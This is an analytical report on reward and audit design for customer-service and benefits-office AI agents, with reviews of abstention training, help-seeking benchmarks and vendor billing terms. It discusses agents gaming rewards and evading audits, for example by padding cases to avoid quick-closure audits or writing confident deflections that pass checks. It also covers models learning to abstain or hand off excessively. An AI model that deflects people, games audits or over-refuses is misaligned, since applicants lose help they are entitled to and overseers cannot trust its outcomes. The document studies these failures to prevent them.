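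Auditors also sometimes fault good work, which limits how large the penalty can be. Suppose the agent scores 0 points for handing a case to a person. If auditors fault 60% of deflections and 10% of the cases the agent handled properly, auditing 5% of cases works with any penalty between 80 and 200 points. Below 80, the agent scores more by deflecting than by helping, and above 200, it does better to hand over everything. If auditors fault 25% of properly handled cases, no penalty works. In this example, auditors must be at least three times as likely to fault a deflection as proper help for any penalty to work.

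### Why audits must cover every closed case

If auditors check only cases that a trigger flagged, r is zero for every deflection the triggers miss. The agent then earns 3 points for those, however large L is. The office also learns nothing about them, just as the queueing system of Saketos and colleagues learns only from the cases it refers.

The office should draw its audit sample from all closed cases, including those marked "resolved", transferred, abandoned or filed as general questions. It should draw the sample after the cases close, so that the agent can't tell which ones auditors will read. Waiting a few weeks also lets auditors see whether the benefit arrived and whether the applicant came back.

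An office can audit suspicious cases more often, but the lowest audit rate matters most. Suppose it sets L at 20 and audits 20% of cases that closed quickly and 1% of the rest, and its auditors make no mistakes. A quick deflection earns the agent 3 − 4 = −1. If the agent adds a few pointless messages, it loses 1 point but faces only the 1% audit rate, so it earns 3 − 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, which is more than it earns by helping. To prevent this, the office has to audit more than 5% of the slower cases.

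### Why a rare, heavy penalty may not work

Raising L takes fewer resources than auditing more cases, but it may have little effect on a language model. Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores.

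*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of a penalty's size. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When a model abstains almost every time, a group of G attempts contains at most one answer. That answer's adjusted score is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but in this case it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

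Rare audits could have the same problem. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at one case, one helps and seven deflect, and auditors have a 5% chance of catching each deflection. In 70% of such groups they catch none, and the helpful attempt gets an adjusted score of −2.6, the lowest in the group. If they catch one deflection, the helpful attempt gets at most 0.4. On average, training pushes the agent away from helping, even if L is a million. For a very large L to work in such a group, auditors would have to catch about 22% of deflections. Che and colleagues don't discuss audits, so this is an inference from their result. They do show that subtracting the average without dividing by the spread preserves the penalty's size, and an office that trains its own agent could use a method that does this.

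### Four changes to the reward

The office can also change what it rewards. This table shows the agent's points when the applicant is entitled to help and there is no audit. The first row assumes perfect checking. The second and third rows keep the 6-point penalty for refusals, but in the third it applies only if a caseworker overturns the refusal, which happens to 60% of wrongful refusals.

| Change | Full help | Open refusal | Vague deflection | What the agent learns | How it can fail |
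|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for verified outcomes, not closures | 1 | −1 | −2 | Help | The check accepts deflections |
| Charge nothing for a justified handoff (worth 0) | 1 | −2 | 3 | Deflect | Needless transfers |
| Credit declines that review confirms | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | Deflect | Reviewers approve wrongful refusals |
| Keep trigger data out of training | 1 | 4 | 3 | Refuse openly | The data leaks back in, and the agent doesn't improve |

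Without an audit, only a reward for verified outcomes teaches the agent to help, and even that depends on how good the check is. If the check accepts a deflection with probability v, deflecting earns 5v − 2, which is more than helping earns when v is above 60%. A check based on the customer's silence and a confident closing message could easily be that lenient. The office must also count a correct denial as a verified outcome. Otherwise the agent loses a point each time it correctly denies a request, and it may learn to grant such requests instead.

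Customer ratings are also an imperfect check. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that ratings fell by 0.858 points in chats that the AI handled without a person. It attributes the fall more to the AI's manner than to unsolved problems, which it also tracks through repeat contacts. An agent rewarded for high ratings might therefore learn to improve its manner without solving more problems.

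A free handoff is most useful in hard cases. Suppose the time spent helping subtracts 7 points instead of 4, so helping earns −2 and deflecting still earns 3. Without a free handoff, helping is the better choice only if rL > 5, where r is the catch rate and L is the charge for getting caught. With one, the agent hands the case over if rL > 3. At a 5% catch rate, this lowers the necessary charge from 100 points to 60.

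The risk is that the agent hands off work it could have done. If the office counts a handoff as a closed case, the handoff earns up to 4 points and scores higher than anything except an equally quick refusal. Even if a handoff earns 0 points, the agent will hand over any case that would take more than 5 points' worth of time, including those it could handle. The office can deduct points for transfers that the caseworker judges needless, but too large a deduction gives the agent a reason to deflect again. Handoffs should also come early. In the Alibaba experiment, people were much less able to restore service quality when they took over after software had detected the customer's frustration.

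Crediting the agent for refusals that caseworkers uphold gives it a reason to refuse openly when refusing is right. A refusal earns 4 points if the caseworker upholds it and −2 if she overturns it. If caseworkers overturn 60% of wrongful refusals, refusing an entitled applicant earns an average of 0.4 points. If they overturn fewer than half, it earns the agent more points than helping. The agent also gains by writing refusals that caseworkers find convincing, whether or not they are correct. The office should therefore base part of the credit on independent reviews by people who haven't read the agent's reasons.

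If the office keeps trigger data out of the training signal, the agent keeps refusing openly and the trigger keeps detecting the refusals. Likewise, the agents in Langlois and Everitt's experiment that ignored overrides kept their bad behavior visible as a result. But caseworkers then have to correct the same mistakes every month. The data can also leak back into training if an intercepted refusal takes longer or doesn't count as closed, or if a manager picks the instructions that produce the fewest handoffs.

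The office could combine these changes by training the agent on the results of random audits, which show whether each audited decision was right, and using trigger counts only to watch for changes in behavior. The agent would then learn from its mistakes without being rewarded for avoiding the trigger.

### Training models to abstain

Most experiments on teaching a model when to decline use factual questions, where the model can answer or say that it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so it should abstain when p is below 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. An office that considers errors worse than this scoring implies needs a larger penalty.

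Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that this reward can make models give up too readily. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with several rewards:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
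| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The reward in the third row cut wrong answers sharply but also left the model with fewer correct answers than before training. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9% and abstentions rose to 83.0%. The Llama result wasn't the best available under that reward, averaging 0.23 points a question when KARL's answers would have earned 0.26. Gao and colleagues explain that early in training, many groups of attempts contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstaining scores highest in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned what it can answer.

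KARL rewards abstaining only when every attempt in the group fails. If at least one attempt is correct, abstaining loses 1 point, the same as a wrong answer. At first, part of the training rewards only correct answers, so that the model explores before it learns to abstain. This comes close to crediting confirmed declines, because the model gets no reward for declining a question it has shown it can answer. However, a model that solves a question one time in ten still fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and would then be rewarded for abstaining.

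Che and colleagues explain why a model can get stuck in this state. If the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts, each adjustment is proportional to σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the closer the model gets to never answering, the less it learns from its reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty to discourage the model from drifting from its original behavior, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor.

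An agent drifts toward declining everything only if answering everything loses points on average. This condition is plausible, since with a penalty of 4 for errors, an agent that is right 78% of the time loses 0.10 points a case. As the agent answers less, its average reward rises toward zero, so a developer watching only the average reward would see steady improvement while the agent learned to decline everything. In tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. The drift is a real risk rather than a certainty, because the proof makes simplifying assumptions that an ordinary language model doesn't meet, and a single run with a larger model eventually recovered.

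Other results are more encouraging. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. With a moderate KL penalty, the model kept the original model's accuracy and mostly abstained where it would have been wrong, even though this reward seems to invite constant abstention. It abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

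Che and colleagues propose removing the choice of whether to answer from training. The model answers every question and, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment, earns points for correct answers and for accurate confidence. The operator applies a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. In their tests, accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered all rose. However, an efficiency reward would still favor overstated confidence.

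### Training agents to ask for help

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming and database tasks in which three to five facts had been hidden or made vague. Partway through a task, the agents could ask a simulated colleague, which revealed a fact only if the question targeted it. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with full information but 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. These models are no longer current, but how they failed is still informative. The GPT models rarely noticed anything was missing. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

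The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 points for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of missing facts it had uncovered. Tasks had an average of 3.8 missing facts, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has at least about a 15% chance of being relevant. This encourages many more questions than a busy office would want, but the office could discourage them by raising the penalty for irrelevant ones.

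Training made the model's questions more relevant and helped it find a larger share of the missing facts. The model also solved more tasks, although neither part of the reward depended on solving them. A model trained only on database tasks improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. These results are good evidence that training can teach an agent to ask for help, but each test used only 30 tasks. The simulated colleague also answered instantly, at no cost and without error. Trinh and colleagues could score each question automatically because they had hidden the facts themselves, but an office would need caseworkers to judge which of its agent's handoffs were justified.

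DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a model to escalate, using worked examples instead of a reward. None of these experiments on abstaining, asking or escalating rewarded the agent for efficiency. They show that a model can learn when to decline or ask when trained to, but not whether it would still do so if it were also rewarded for speed and closed cases.

### Training under a cost penalty

Two experiments with customer-service agents come closer. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained agents to settle complaints about late, damaged or missing orders. The reward combined the simulated customer's satisfaction with a score for good conduct, and subtracted a penalty for each voucher the agent issued. The company wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

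| Penalty on vouchers | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted during training | 30.8% | 2.74 |

With the fixed penalty, the agent gave out fewer vouchers than the budget allowed, and customers were least satisfied. The adjusted penalty rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it spends less. Results varied by about 0.1 between tests, so the gap between no penalty and a fixed one is too small to mean much, but the advantage of the adjusted penalty is more convincing. The study didn't measure whether customers who were refused a voucher were entitled to one, so we can't tell how many refusals were wrongful. It also tested a budget for vouchers, not handoffs. A handoff budget could backfire, because the penalty would rise just when more cases needed a person.

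*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes an attempt to penalize unhelpful answers directly. Professional quality assessors reviewed 674 of a support agent's answers, and the researchers turned their criticisms into 14 automatic checks. They kept the ten that most clearly separated the agent's answers from those of human staff and added a penalty for failing to address what the customer wanted. Replacing an earlier check on rule compliance with this combination raised the share of answers that matched the customer's intent by 10 percentage points. The final reward also penalized excessive text, which mildly rewards efficiency but is unrelated to closing cases. An office could build similar checks from its audit findings, but it would still need new random audits to see whether the agent had learned to pass the checks without helping.

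### What customer-service vendors charge for

Companies that rent an agent often pay its vendor for each "resolution", and the definition of that word determines whether the vendor gets paid when a customer gives up. The terms below show what two vendors get paid for, but they aren't evidence that either vendor's agent turns people away or is trained on billing data.

Fin is an agent from the company formerly called Intercom, which Salesforce agreed to buy in June 2026, according to PYMNTS. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, gives its prices for customer service by chat and email:

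| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if frustrated | $0.99 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the company set up to end in a handoff | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration, and Fin hands over | Nothing |
| Fin admits that it has no answer and a member of staff replies | Nothing |
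| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | Nothing |

A customer who gives up after a vague answer therefore counts as an "assumed resolution", and the vendor earns as much as if Fin had solved the problem. The vendor earns nothing when Fin replies that it has no answer. A clarifying question is riskier for the vendor than a weak answer, because a customer who leaves after the question brings in no money. By default, Fin hands the conversation to a human when it detects frustration, which works against this incentive.

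A customer's request for a person doesn't always prevent the charge. If the company has set Fin to collect information before a handoff and the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom still bills the conversation as resolved. A reply from staff doesn't cancel the charge either. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom employee corrects an earlier statement that it would.

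The vendor refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But a post from August 2026, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, points out that a customer who emails three days later instead doesn't trigger the refund.

Zendesk, another large vendor, has a stricter definition. Under the terms it introduced on May 18, 2026, Zendesk sorts the conversations its agent contributes to into three tiers:

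- An "assisted escalation" is one that the agent started and a person finished. It doesn't use up the customer company's prepaid allowance.
- A "contained resolution" is one that the agent handled without the customer asking for more help. It doesn't use up the allowance either.
- A "verified resolution" also has to pass a check. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk bills only for these.

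Zendesk's earlier terms already limited charges to requests resolved without escalation to a person. Under the new terms, Zendesk still charges nothing for conversations that a person finishes, but gives them their own tier so that companies can see them in their reports. PYMNTS reports in one place that Zendesk "no longer charges" for these conversations and in another that it "charges them accordingly", but Zendesk's own pages support neither account.

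Zendesk also says it never charges for abandoned chats, but that depends on the language model recognizing them. After 72 hours of silence, a customer who gave up can be told apart from a satisfied one only by the text of the conversation. If the agent's last message sounds confident, the model may accept it, as the judges in Advani's tests often did.

The May change matters more for what managers see. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts contained ones too. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones, 300 assisted escalations and 100 in which the agent did nothing useful. The change raises the reported rate from 40% to 60%, although customers get the same service. Each handoff lowers the rate under either formula. A manager who adjusts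 the agent to raise this rate could therefore reward it for keeping people away from staff, even though Zendesk earns nothing from the unverified cases.

Both vendors have better terms than the WISeR contracts, which pay for denials that are not overturned. A company can improve on these vendors' terms by auditing a random sample of all conversations and claiming money back from the vendor for customers who gave up. Fin's vendor earns $0.99 when such a customer leaves and nothing if Fin hands her to a person. If the company catches 5% of these cases, it has to claim back more than $19.80 for each one it catches, 20 times the price, to make handoff more profitable for the vendor.
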